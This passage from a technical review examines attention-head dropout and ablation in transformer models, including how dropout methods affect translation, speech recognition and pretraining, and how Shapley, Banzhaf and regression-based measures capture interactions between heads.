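| Romanian | 50% | 40% | 23% | +0.68 | +0.78 |
| Vietnamese | 56% | 47% | 20% | +0.36 | −0.13 |
| Turkish | 50% | 41% | 16% | +0.27 | +0.19 |

Measured this way, random masking reduced inequality between heads by only 9% to 20%, compared with 51% to 68% for importance masking. Yet random masking produced better translations in eight of the nine comparisons, counting three tests of translation from English. Its average gain was 0.54 BLEU, against 0.31 for importance masking.

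If unequal heads were what held the models back, importance masking should have helped most, because it did most to equalise them. Sun and colleagues suggest that it is too harsh and restricts the model. This is plausible, because the model trains on each batch without that batch's most important heads but uses all its heads at test time. This mismatch could offset the benefit of more equal heads.

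The results count against a simple version of their hypothesis. Most of the benefit of random masking came with only a modest reduction in relative inequality, so the benefit may have had another source. The obvious candidate is that random masking reduces overfitting, as ordinary dropout does. If so, one might expect larger gains with less training data, but the results do not show this. The Chinese set was the largest, with 1.34 million sentence pairs, and had some of the largest gains. The Vietnamese and Turkish sets had 133,000 and 207,000 pairs and gained less. However, the languages and their typical scores also differ, so this is weak evidence either way.

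Models trained with HeadMask lost less translation quality than models trained without it when Sun and colleagues masked the most important heads after training. Masking 36 or 54 heads during training instead of 18 made the models more robust to this.

### More similar heads in speech recognition

Zhang and colleagues came to random masking after observing that some heads in speech recognition models had attention weights close to an identity matrix, so each position attended almost entirely to itself. They suspected that the models could do without these heads, since they move hardly any information between positions.

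Zhang and colleagues tested this on recordings of people reading newspaper text. The full model had 48 encoder heads, and 3.5% of the characters in its transcripts were wrong on one test set and 4.6% on another. A model trained from scratch without the four heads in the top encoder layer did slightly better, with error rates of 3.4% and 4.5%. Searching for the best set of heads to leave out would have taken too long, so they removed heads at random during training and kept all of them at test time. On this dataset, random removal produced the same error rates as leaving out the top layer's heads, which is no evidence that the model had learned to make better use of its extra heads.

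Random removal had a clearer effect on harder recordings. Zhang and colleagues trained models on 260 hours of telephone conversations and measured the word error rate, which counts words that are wrong, missing or added as a percentage of the words spoken. A drop rate of 0.125 lowered the error rate from 9.0% to 8.6% on one test set and from 18.1% to 17.2% on the other. They got similar improvements with two more random seeds. On recordings of meetings, a drop rate of 0.1 lowered the error rate from 25.8% to 24.6%.

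This is a cleaner comparison than the one for DropHead, because the models with and without head removal used the same rate of ordinary dropout. It shows that removing whole heads can help on top of dropping single units. The models went through the telephone data 50 times, however, so there was plenty of opportunity for overfitting. Training loss was higher with head removal in every epoch while test errors fell, as one would expect from a method that reduces overfitting. (Part of the loss difference arises because heads were missing during training.)

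Zhang and colleagues also looked at what the heads had learned. For each pair of heads in a layer, they compared the attention weights at every position and averaged the similarities:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{A^a_i \cdot A^b_i}{\lVert A^a_i \rVert\, \lVert A^b_i \rVert}$$

Here $A^a_i$ is the list of attention weights that head $a$ uses at position $i$. A value near 1 means two heads attend to the same places. In the encoder, heads were more similar in the model trained with random removal.

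Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that every head had learned the most essential patterns and could still add some information of its own. They think the ordinary model's heads differed more because some picked up inessential details. If so, random masking makes better use of the available heads.

The other interpretation is that random removal spread copies of the same function across the layer. The penalty formula predicts this, since the easiest way to protect against losing a head is to have another that does the same thing. On this reading, the heads become more equal in importance and more redundant, because each has others that can replace it. The layer is then more like a team that trains several players for the same position in case one gets injured than like the footballer whose left foot learns to play as well as the right.

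The similarity scores are better evidence of shared functions than of new specialisation, but they can't show how much the heads have in common, because two heads can attend to the same sounds and pass on different features of them. The error rates fell, so the heads probably did not become exact copies, which would have made most of the layer redundant.

### Random removal compared with learned selection

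Peng and colleagues tested a particularly simple form of head dropout as a baseline for another method. They started from the fact that a layer's output is the average of $H$ smaller layers, each with a different head missing and the rest scaled up. With $o_j$ as the output of head $j$,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{H} o_j = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\left(\frac{H}{H-1}\sum_{j \neq i} o_j\right)$$

Each head appears in $H-1$ of the smaller layers, which cancels the scaling. Peng and colleagues call each smaller layer an "expert". In their baseline, training uses one expert chosen at random, so each layer of eight heads loses exactly one head. At test time the model averages all the experts, which reproduces the ordinary layer.

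In their main method, a small network assigns each expert a weight based on the input. Training alternates between two kinds of step. The first updates the small network and leaves the heads unchanged. The second picks an expert according to the current weights and updates only that expert. This amounts to head dropout with probabilities that depend on the input.

| Task | Ordinary model | One random head removed | Learned selection |
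|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 4.5 million pairs (BLEU) | 27.6 | 27.7 | 28.4 |
| German to English, 160,000 pairs (BLEU) | 34.6 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Predicting Wikipedia text (perplexity, lower is better) | 19.03 | 19.26 | 18.71 |

Random removal barely helped on the large translation dataset and made the language model worse. Peng and colleagues suggest that it helped more on the smaller dataset because it reduced overfitting. DropHead gained half a point from a constant drop rate on the larger dataset, but with a higher drop rate and a bigger model, which is more likely to overfit.

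Learned selection did considerably better on all three tasks. It lets the model rely on different heads for different sentences, rather than trying to make all heads equally useful for every input. In the first encoder layer, each expert was the top choice for between 9% and 16% of the sentences, so none dominated. The gain suggests that using heads differently may be more valuable than making them interchangeable. But the method also adds a small network to every layer. When Peng and colleagues trained that network and the heads together, instead of in alternating steps, the benefit disappeared in English-to-German translation, so the gain depended on how they trained the model as well as on its ability to select heads.

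The randomly trained English-to-German model's score on the development data fell from 26.6 to an average of 25.8 when it was run with one random expert per layer, as it had been throughout training. If every head had a perfect copy in the same layer, removing one should have made almost no difference, so the heads made separate contributions even in a model trained with random removal.

### Dropping layers instead of heads

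Head dropout may also be less effective than dropping larger parts of a model. Fan and colleagues compared several kinds of structured dropout in a language model trained on Wikipedia text. Dropping heads alone worked less well than dropping whole layers, or dropping attention layers and feed-forward blocks separately, though it was useful when combined with them. LayerDrop, which drops whole layers, lowered a 16-layer model's perplexity from 18.7 to 18.3 at a rate of 0.2.

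LayerDrop keeps or removes all the heads in a layer together, so better balance between heads can't be the main reason for this gain. The gain more likely comes from general protection against overfitting and less dependence on any one layer. These effects could also account for much of what head dropout achieves.

Fan and colleagues also used LayerDrop to pretrain RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer. LayerDrop changed the 24-layer model's scores on four language tasks by no more than 0.4 percentage points. But it allowed them to train a 48-layer model and to remove layers from models after training. Its benefits for a large pretrained model were therefore mostly practical.

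### Head dropout in large-scale pretraining

No one seems to have published a test of head dropout alone in pretraining a large language model. Zhou and colleagues left pretraining BERT with DropHead to future work. The nearest equivalent is *Evolving Subnetwork Training for Large Language Models* (2024), which describes a method that uses a random subset of heads in each layer at every training step. The method also samples columns of the feed-forward blocks and skips random layers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of masking heads.

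Other recent methods make heads less equal on purpose. *Flextron* (2024) sorts the heads in each layer of a trained language model by importance, then trains smaller versions of the model that keep only the first few. The top heads get more training because they belong to every version. *Star Elastic* (2026) also ranks heads by importance to decide which parts smaller models should keep. A clear ranking of heads is useful to an engineer who wants models of several sizes.

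Some researchers use head dropout after pretraining to make particular behaviour more robust. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) applies it during safety training so that a model's refusal of harmful requests does not depend on a few heads.

### When a model sees each text once

Language models usually process most of their pretraining text only about once, which leaves little opportunity for overfitting. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested whether ordinary dropout still helps in this case. They trained BERT and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, using different drop rates in the attention and feed-forward blocks.

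Models trained without dropout predicted text better. Without dropout, the Pythia models were also better at recognising grammatical sentences, and BERT was better at answering questions about a passage. In the larger Pythia model, a drop rate of 0.3 did more harm than 0.15. Using dropout only for the first 35% of training also gave worse results than not using it at all.

The early dropout result is relevant to the early-lead hypothesis because it shows that adding noise at the start of training does not always improve the model. But ordinary dropout rarely removes a whole head, so it would do little to stop one head from dominating. DropHead improved translation in an experiment where ordinary dropout in the attention layers had no effect, so results for one kind of dropout may not hold for the other.

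In the same experiment, one method of changing the facts stored in a model worked better on BERT models trained without dropout, while another worked equally well on models trained with and without it. The researchers suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, which makes the fact harder to edit, but they did not look for such copies directly.

### When a model sees the same text many times

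Single-pass training may become less common. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) argues that computing power is becoming plentiful compared with text, so developers will have to reuse a fixed dataset for many epochs. In the experiments of *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), the loss on new text reached its lowest point after about 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, although the training loss kept falling. Such overfitting makes methods that reduce it more valuable again. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that when data was limited, the best weight decay, which keeps weights small, was 30 times the usual setting.

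Dropout can also help in this situation, depending on where it is applied. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 600 million parameters on the same 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs. Its average score on six tests was 46.8 without dropout and 51.3 with a drop rate of 0.1 in the feed-forward blocks. Dropping attention weights at the same rate stopped the loss on new text from rising but did not significantly improve the test results. They did not try dropping whole heads.

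Whether noise helps can depend on how many times a model sees the same text. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) tested a different kind of noise, randomly varying how text is split into tokens so that a model sees different tokens when the text is repeated. This raised the loss by 0.021 bits per byte after one epoch and by 0.010 after four, but lowered it by 0.022 after eight and by 0.154 after 16.

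A good test of the early-lead hypothesis would be to compare the effects of head dropout when the training data is repeated different numbers of times. If head dropout only reduces overfitting, it should raise the loss when a model sees each text once and lower it after many repetitions. If it also corrects a harmful imbalance between heads, it could help even on the first pass. A failure to help on the first pass would be harder to interpret, because the harm from training with missing heads might outweigh the benefit of a better balance.

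## Do heads act separately or together?

Tests that remove one head at a time can miss functions that several heads share, whether or not the model was trained with random masks. To find out whether heads act separately or together, researchers have to remove several at once and check whether the damage equals the sum of the damage from removing each one alone.

### Duplicates and chains

Suppose a model has three heads. Heads 1 and 2 are duplicates, so either one alone contributes the same 4 points as both together. Head 3 contributes 2 points by itself.

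| Heads removed | Points lost | Sum of the single effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 6 | 2 |

Removing the heads one at a time gives 0, 0 and 2. A model in which heads 1 and 2 did nothing would give the same results, so this test can't distinguish duplicate heads that are useful from heads that do nothing.

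Removing heads one at a time can also overstate their importance. An induction head, for example, usually relies on a head in an earlier layer. If the two together add 4 points to the model's score but neither adds anything alone, removing either one lowers the score by 4 points. The individual effects then add up to 8 points, twice what the pair contributes.

With $D(S)$ as the damage from removing a set of heads $S$, the interaction between two heads is

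$$I(i,j) = D(\{i,j\}) - D(\{i\}) - D(\{j\})$$

The interaction is +4 for the duplicates, −4 for the chain, and zero for heads that act separately. Heads that aren't copies can also have a positive interaction when a later part of the model makes up for a missing head (self-repair).

### How damage grows with the drop rate

Random masks remove heads in combination, so they can reveal interactions that single removals miss. At drop rate $p$, the mask removes head 3 with probability $p$ and both duplicates with probability $p^2$. The expected loss is therefore

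$$\mathbb{E}[D] = 4p^2 + 2p$$

| Drop rate | Expected loss | Prediction from single effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5.04 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 |

The slope of this curve at $p = 0$ is 2, the sum of the single effects, because at very low drop rates a mask hardly ever removes two heads at once. The curve then bends upwards because of the duplicates. The same is true of any number of heads:

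$$\mathbb{E}[D] = p\sum_i D(\{i\}) + p^2\sum_{i<j} I(i,j) + \dots$$

Later terms cover groups of three or more heads, and a group's interaction contributes only when the mask removes every head in it. The slope at zero therefore depends only on the effects of removing single heads, and the curvature there is twice the sum of the pair interactions.

In a large model, even a low drop rate involves much more than the effects of removing single heads. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs of heads, and at a drop rate of 0.1 an average mask removes both heads in more than 5,000 of them. Small interactions between heads can then add up to a large effect.

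An upward bend in the average damage is a sign of interactions, but a straight line does not rule them out, because the curve shows only their sum and positive and negative interactions can cancel out. For example, adding the two-head chain to the three-head example increases the expected loss by $4(1-(1-p)^2) = 8p - 4p^2$. The total is then exactly $10p$, a straight line, even though four of the five heads interact.

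### Banzhaf and Shapley values

To score a single head in a way that takes account of the others, one can average the effect of removing it over many random masks. In the example, removing head 1 matters only if head 2 is already missing, so its average effect at drop rate $p$ is $4p$. Head 3 always costs 2. For a model with $H$ heads, the average effect of removing head $h$ is

$$\Delta_h(p) = \sum_{S} p^{|S|}(1-p)^{H-1-|S|}\big[D(S \cup \{h\}) - D(S)\big]$$

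where $S$ runs over every set of the other heads and $|S|$ is the number of heads in it.

This formula comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a group's earnings among its members. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the mathematician Guillermo Owen extended games from fixed groups to groups that each player joins with some probability. Here the players are attention heads, and each stays in the model with probability $1-p$.

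At $p = 0.5$, every mask is equally likely, and the formula gives a plain average over all sets of other heads. This average is the head's Banzhaf value, which *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) defines as a player's average contribution over all the groups that do not already include it. Averaging over every drop rate from 0 to 1 instead gives the Shapley value:

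$$\phi_h = \int_0^1 \Delta_h(p)\,dp = \sum_S \frac{|S|!\,(H-1-|S|)!}{H!}\big[D(S \cup \{h\}) - D(S)\big]$$

This sum gives equal total weight to every possible number of missing heads, whereas in a large model nearly all masks at $p = 0.5$ remove about half the heads. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) interprets the difference by treating the players' chances of joining as unknown. Averaging over those chances leads to Banzhaf's measure if each player has its own chance, and to Shapley's if all players share one.

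In the three-head example, both methods give each duplicate a value of 2, because $4p$ is 2 at $p = 0.5$ and also averages 2 over the whole range. Head 3 gets 2 as well, so the values add up to 6, the total damage from removing every head. Shapley values always add up to the total damage, but Banzhaf values may not. If there were ten duplicates and the model lost 4 points only when all of them were removed, each would have an average effect of $4p^9$. Their Shapley values would be 0.4 each, which adds up to 4, but their Banzhaf values would be about 0.008 each.

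Calculating either value exactly would mean testing every possible mask, so researchers estimate them from a sample of masks. *DU-Shapley* (2023) describes one method based on Owen's result. To apply it to heads, researchers would pick a drop rate at random between 0 and 1, mask the other heads at that rate, and measure the model with and without the head being evaluated. The average difference over many repetitions approaches the Shapley value.

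Both values correct the mistake of treating the duplicates as worthless, but they don't show what caused it. All three heads score 2, even though removing head 3 damages the model and removing head 1 alone does not. The two heads in the chain would also score 2 each, despite having the opposite interaction. *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-convex Games* notes that, in general, interactions do not appear explicitly in the original Shapley value formula. A head's value is its fair share of the total, which can be very different from the damage caused by removing it.

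### Shapley head pruning

Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, used Shapley values to look for heads that make a model worse. Michel and colleagues' importance score isn't suited to this because it ignores whether a head helps or hurts. Held and Yang trained XLM-R, a multilingual model with 144 heads, on English examples of two tasks, then tested it in other languages. The tasks were labelling parts of speech and judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

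To estimate the values, they removed heads in random order and measured the change in accuracy after each removal, using 512 examples per language. Each head is equally likely to come at any point in the order, so when runs continue until every head is removed, its average effect gives equal weight to each possible number of heads already missing.

They stopped measuring a head once they were confident that it was not harmful. After $t$ measurements with average $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the true average $\mu$ satisfies

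$$|\hat\mu - \mu| \le \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(3/\delta)}{t}} + \frac{3R\ln(3/\delta)}{t}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. They set $R$, the range of possible effects, to 1 and $\delta$ to 0.1. The last term is then about $10.2/t$, so establishing the sign of a one-point effect takes more than 1,000 measurements even if they all agree. This helps to explain why the method needed about 100 times as much computation as the gradient-based score.

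They also stopped each run once fewer than half the heads remained, because they wanted the scores to describe heads in a mostly intact model. The scores are therefore not true Shapley values. In a model with many heads, stopping halfway is roughly the same as averaging over drop rates from 0 to 0.5 instead of 0 to 1. The table shows how this would affect several kinds of head.

| Head | Removed alone | Average up to half removed | Full Shapley value |
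|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, worth 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One of two duplicates, jointly worth 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| One of ten duplicates, jointly worth 4 | 0 | 0.0008 | 0.4 |
| One of a two-head chain, jointly worth 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Stopping early therefore gives too little value to heads that duplicate each other and too much to heads that work in a chain. If many heads perform the same function, their scores fall almost to zero, as they do in single-removal tests. Held and Yang found that many heads had values close to zero, but those heads may still have been in use.

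The method found harmful heads. On the sentence-pair task, removing the four to nine heads with negative values, about 4% of all heads, raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points across 15 languages. The largest gain was in Chinese, from 73.5% to 77.2%. Removing the same number of heads chosen by the gradient-based score raised accuracy by an average of only 0.4 points, and removing them at random lowered it by about 3.5 points.

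Much of the improvement may come from one head, the fifth in layer six. It had a negative value in every language except Swahili, and in each of those languages it was one of the two most harmful heads. Removing heads one at a time might also have identified it, but Held and Yang did not include that comparison. The gains therefore show that signed scores are useful, but they are weaker evidence that averaging over combinations of heads is necessary.

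The labelling results varied more. Accuracy improved in six of 13 languages, and the method removed no heads in the other seven. In Chinese, removing the 18 heads chosen by the method raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%, but removing 18 random heads also raised it, to 55.3%.

Held and Yang also removed heads from the lowest to the highest score on the sentence-pair task. With 44% of the heads left, the model was 12.2 points more accurate than one pruned by the gradient-based score, and 15.1 points more accurate than one pruned by Shapley values estimated without the two stopping rules. Estimates made without those rules should be less biased, but they include many measurements of models that have already lost most of their heads, which may be too noisy to help with the ranking.

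### Heads that serve related grammar

Shapley values can also show whether different abilities depend on the same heads. Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, calculated them for 67 English grammatical constructions, such as subject-verb agreement. They used BERT and RoBERTa, which have 144 heads each, and lightly trained both models to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair. They followed Held and Yang's sampling method, including the rule of stopping once fewer than half the heads remained.

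Each construction then had a list of 144 values, and Fekete and Bjerva sorted the lists into ten clusters by similarity. Related constructions often ended up in the same cluster, and six of the clusters were similar in both models. To test the clusters in BERT, they masked the ten most valuable heads for one construction and measured accuracy on the others. In three of the six clusters, accuracy fell significantly more on constructions in the same cluster than on those outside it. Only two of 125 random clusters showed such a difference.

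This is good evidence that related constructions share heads, but it doesn't show whether those heads act together or separately. Two constructions could depend on the same ten heads whether the heads form a chain or each make a small, separate contribution.

The pruning results hint that the heads interact. As Fekete and Bjerva masked more of the top heads, average accuracy fell at a nearly constant rate. If the heads acted separately, accuracy should have fallen fastest at first, when the most valuable heads were masked, and then more slowly. The steady decline could mean that masking the first heads made the later ones more important, or just that the top heads were similarly valuable.

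### Fitting an additive model to random masks

Testing each head separately against many masks is slow. Regression is more efficient because every masked run provides information about all the heads at once. The researcher draws random masks, records the model's score under each one, and finds the additive formula that best predicts the scores:

$$\hat f(m) = b + \sum_h w_h m_h$$

Here $m_h$ is 1 if head $h$ is present and 0 if not. With independent masks and enough data, the weight $w_h$ is the average score with the head minus the average score without it. This is the earlier average effect $\Delta_h(p)$, so at a drop rate of 0.5 the weights are Banzhaf values.

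In the three-head example, each weight at $p = 0.5$ is 2. The table compares the formula's predictions of the points lost with the true losses when head 3 is present. (If head 3 is missing, both numbers rise by 2.)

| Heads removed | True loss | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 3 |

The formula's prediction is wrong by one point for every possible mask, yet the formula explains 75% of the variance in the losses (a correlation of 0.87). An additive fit can therefore predict the losses under random masks well without showing that heads 1 and 2 are duplicates. It measures how much each head matters on average at the drop rate used to fit it, but not which heads can replace each other or which depend on each other.

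The weights also change with the drop rate. At $p = 0.05$, each duplicate has a weight of 0.2, while head 3 has a weight of 2. Someone who fitted the formula at this rate would conclude that head 3 matters ten times as much as head 1, whereas the two would seem equally important at $p = 0.5$.

### COAR

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) tested how well additive fits work in large networks. Its method, COAR, fits a separate additive formula for each input and checks it against random ablations not used in the fitting. The formula predicts the margin between the scores of the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one.

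Shah and colleagues ran one test on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 convolutional filters (small pattern detectors). They ran the model 100,000 times for each image, each time setting a random 5% of the filters to zero. COAR's predictions for new ablations of the same size had a correlation of 0.65 with the true results, compared with 0.34 for predictions made by adding up the effects of single removals. COAR still did better with a fifth of the data, which is fewer runs than it takes to remove each filter once. The effects of single removals were therefore a poor guide to the effects of removing groups, as one would expect if the filters interact.

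However, a correlation of 0.65 means the additive formula accounts for only about 42% of the variance. The rest could come from interactions between heads or from errors in estimating so many weights.

The predictions were best when the share of components ablated matched the share used for fitting. In a smaller image classifier, formulas fitted with 10% of the filters missing had a correlation of 0.74 at that level and 0.68 with 15% missing. For ResNet-50, formulas fitted at 5% worked better for small ablations and those fitted at 10% worked better for large ones. This pattern is expected if a component's average effect depends on how many others are missing.

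None of these components were attention heads. Even in the main test on a vision transformer, Shah and colleagues treated 82,944 separate rows of weight matrices as the components. They split up language models in a similar way. With 2.5% of the components removed, the correlation was 0.85 for GPT-2 on simple stories and 0.66 for Phi-2 on yes-or-no questions. Removing scattered rows usually leaves most of each head working, so whole heads may interact more strongly than these results suggest.

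### ProxySPEX

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, fitted interactions between whole heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They studied three groups of three layers (96 heads per group), one group each from the beginning, middle and end of the network. For each group, they drew 5,000 masks that kept or removed each head with equal probability, and left the other layers intact. They scaled up the surviving heads in each layer to compensate for the missing ones, as DropHead does. They scored each mask by the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice US history questions from the MMLU benchmark.

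With 96 heads there are 4,560 pairs and 142,880 groups of three, too many to estimate separately from 5,000 results. ProxySPEX first fits a set of small decision trees that predict the score from the mask. A tree can split on whether head 1 is masked and then, only if it is, on whether head 2 is masked too. It can therefore represent duplicate heads, where masking one matters only if the other is also masked. The method then converts the trees into a sum of effects for single heads, pairs and larger groups.

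The three-head example shows what this sum looks like. Let $z_h$ be 1 if head $h$ is missing and −1 if it is present. The points lost are exactly

$$D = 2 + z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + z_1 z_2$$

The single-head terms have the same coefficient for all three heads, and the last term is the interaction between heads 1 and 2. When each head is equally likely to be present or missing, each term except the constant contributes its squared coefficient to the variance. The interaction accounts for one quarter of the variance, the part the additive formula could not explain.

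Butler and colleagues used the fitted effects to choose which heads to keep, then tested the pruned models on the other 111 questions. They compared these models with ones pruned using LASSO, an additive fit that sets many small weights to zero, and with the best of 5,000 random sets of the same size. ProxySPEX gave the highest accuracy at all three pruning levels in all three groups of layers. Random search is unlikely to find the best set, since there are more than 10²⁷ ways to keep 48 heads out of 96. The advantage over LASSO is more informative, because it suggests that accounting for interactions helps identify which heads can be removed together.

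The test was small, though. Each question counts for 0.9 percentage points, and a model that gets 60% right has a standard error of nearly five points. Comparisons between methods are more reliable than that standard error suggests, because every method was tested on the same questions. But the test covered only one school subject, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about the whole model.

Butler and colleagues also found that interactions between heads, especially those in the same layer, accounted for much more of the variation in deeper layers. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so any interaction between them must arise after the layer adds their outputs together, or from how the experiment measures the result.

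The scaling rule may account for some of the apparent interaction. Its factor depends on how many heads remain in the layer, so even heads that work separately will seem to interact. But the rule is the same at every depth, so it would not by itself explain the increase with depth. The effects of single heads may also be weaker in late layers, where removing attention did the least harm in earlier experiments. Interactions would then make up a larger share of the total even if they were no stronger.

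Whether heads act together can also depend on how the experimenter scores the model. Suppose the correct answer leads by 1.5 points and two heads each add 1 point to that lead. Removing either head leaves the answer correct, but removing both makes it wrong. The heads' effects on the lead are additive, yet scoring by accuracy makes the heads look like duplicates.

### Testing every combination in one layer

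Qu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative or Competitive?*, avoided this problem by measuring the log-odds of the correct answer, $\ln(q/(1-q))$, where $q$ is its probability. This score changes smoothly even when the answer stays the same. They also reduced the number of combinations by treating heads that share keys and values as one group. Each layer they studied had eight groups, and so only 256 possible masks. To disable a group, they made its attention weights nearly equal instead of setting its output to zero.

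For each combination of groups, they calculated the Harsanyi dividend, the part of the combination's value that its smaller parts do not explain. With $v(S)$ as the score when only the groups in $S$ work normally, the dividend of a pair is

$$w(\{i,j\}) = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

Most dividends were close to zero, but a few were strongly positive and some were negative. If this pattern is typical, a few important interactions could account for most of the joint behaviour within a layer, which would make methods such as ProxySPEX practical. The experiment did not cover interactions between layers.

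Redundant heads would also produce the negative dividends that Qu and colleagues interpret as a sign of competition. In the three-head example, heads 1 and 2 are worth 4 points each on their own and 4 together, so their dividend is −4, although neither interferes with the other. Showing that heads compete would require an experiment in which the model does better with one head than with both.

Dividends also build up from a layer in which every group is disabled, so they may be a poor guide to interactions in a nearly intact model. Calculating the dividend of all eight groups together means adding and subtracting 256 scores, so small errors in those scores can add up to a large one.

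### Interaction scores that do not measure performance

Some researchers look for interactions between heads without masking any. *Multi-Head Attention Is a Multi-Player Game* (2026) builds a table of interactions from similarities in the heads' weights and gradients. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) uses attention patterns instead. In Bouchaffra's theory, heads are players in a game and minimise a quantity called free energy. After several simplifying assumptions, he scores a set of heads by the entropy of their attention patterns, which measures how much the patterns vary between inputs.

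Bouchaffra gave three language models 500 maths problems and recorded which token each head attended to most at each position. The interaction between two heads is their mutual information, which measures how well one head's pattern predicts the other's:

$$I(i;j) = H_i + H_j - H_{ij}$$

where $H_i$ is the entropy of head $i$'s patterns and $H_{ij}$ is the entropy of the two heads' patterns taken together. In the first layer of BERT, nearly every pair scored about 6.215, and Bouchaffra concluded that the heads were highly redundant.

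But 6.215 is also the natural logarithm of 500, the highest entropy that 500 examples can produce. If a head's pattern is different for every example, its entropy is ln 500. The joint entropy of two such heads is also ln 500, because there are only 500 combinations. Their mutual information is then ln 500 + ln 500 − ln 500 = 6.215, even if the heads attend to unrelated things. The scores in BERT probably reflect the small number of examples.

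The results for groups of three have the same problem. Bouchaffra reports that their scores were always negative and takes this as evidence of redundancy. But if two heads have a different pattern for every problem and the third varies less, the formula gives minus the third head's entropy. In GPT-2, the lowest pair scores were about 5.4 and involved head 1, which had the least varied attention. If this explanation is right, the score for heads 0, 1 and 2 should be about −5.4, and it was −5.403.

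When Bouchaffra pruned GPT-2, removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing a random 20% raised it to about 38.0. At 12% or less, random removal sometimes did better. The advantage at 20% suggests the scores contain some useful information, though not necessarily about interactions between heads. If most patterns are unique, the ranking depends almost entirely on how much each head's attention varies, so the method may simply remove heads that attend to much the same places whatever the input.

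## Are redundant heads idle, or needed only for some inputs?

Removing heads in combination can reveal duplicates, but it cannot reveal a function that the test inputs never use. A head that tracks variable names in computer code might do nothing while the model processes a novel. If researchers test the model only on novels, the head will look redundant whichever other heads they remove with it.

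### How an average hides a rare function

Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 test questions right, including seven of the ten questions for which one head is essential. If masking that head makes the model get all ten wrong, its score falls from 70% to 69.3%. The standard error of a score on 1,000 questions is about 1.4 percentage points, so a fall of 0.7 points is easy to mistake for noise.

If inputs of type $k$ make up a share $\pi_k$ of the test, and removing head $h$ does damage $D_k(h)$ on them, the average damage is

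$$D(h) = \sum_k \pi_k D_k(h)$$

This average can be close to zero because the head matters only for rare inputs, or because it helps with some inputs and does equal harm on others. The importance score of Michel and colleagues takes absolute values before averaging, so opposite effects don't cancel, but a head that matters only for rare inputs can still score close to zero. A head with a slope of 2 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest gets a score of 0.02, the same as a head with a slope of 0.02 on every input.

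A small test may not include the rare inputs that need a particular head. If they make up 1% of all inputs, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. Drawing more random head masks doesn't help, because each mask is tested on the same inputs.

### The same heads matter on similar data

Michel and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the test set. For the translation model, they repeated the single-head removals on a second English-to-French set, built to differ from the model's training data. For BERT, they compared two sets of sentence pairs from different kinds of text. In both models, the effects of removing individual heads had a correlation above 0.5 between the two datasets. The heads with the largest effects on one dataset tended to have large effects on the other, and they suggest that these heads are "universally" important.

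A correlation of 0.5 means that the effects on one dataset explain only a quarter of the variance in the effects on the other. The true correlation may be higher, because most of the effects were too small to measure reliably, and noise lowers a correlation. The result is good evidence that a head's importance carries over from one style of text to another. But because each model performed the same task on both datasets, it provides little evidence about whether a head that seems useless for translation would matter for arithmetic.

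### Heads that matter for one ability

Heads that are vital for one ability can look redundant on a broad test. Besides the five maths heads in Llama 3.1 8B, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports a group of five heads for each of three other abilities. The table shows the effect of setting each group to zero. The general score is the average of four standard tests of reasoning and knowledge.

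| Ability | Change on the ability's own test (points) | Change in the general score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | −40.6 | −1.0 |
| Writing code | −11.7 | −0.7 |
| Swearing | −80.0 | −0.5 |
| Rhyming | −18.3 | −2.7 |

Removing the five maths heads barely changed the general score, so that score alone is a poor measure of how much the model needs them. They matter for more than one set of questions, since removing them also cut accuracy on a separate arithmetic test by 60 points.

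The search also found a few heads, mostly in the first two layers, that matter for many abilities. Removing one of them lowered the maths average by 81 points and the general score by 38, which supports the idea that some heads are universally important. But the researchers excluded such heads from the sets in the table, so the small changes in the general score partly reflect this choice.

The share of heads that seem irrelevant also depends on the task. *Causal Head Gating* trained a gate for each head twice without changing the model's weights, once with a slight push towards open gates and once towards closed ones. A helpful head's gate stays open both times, a harmful head's gate stays closed, and an irrelevant head's gate follows the push. In Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, about 63% of heads were irrelevant for questions about syntax and 65% for common sense, but only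 39% for maths.

### Heads that switch on and off

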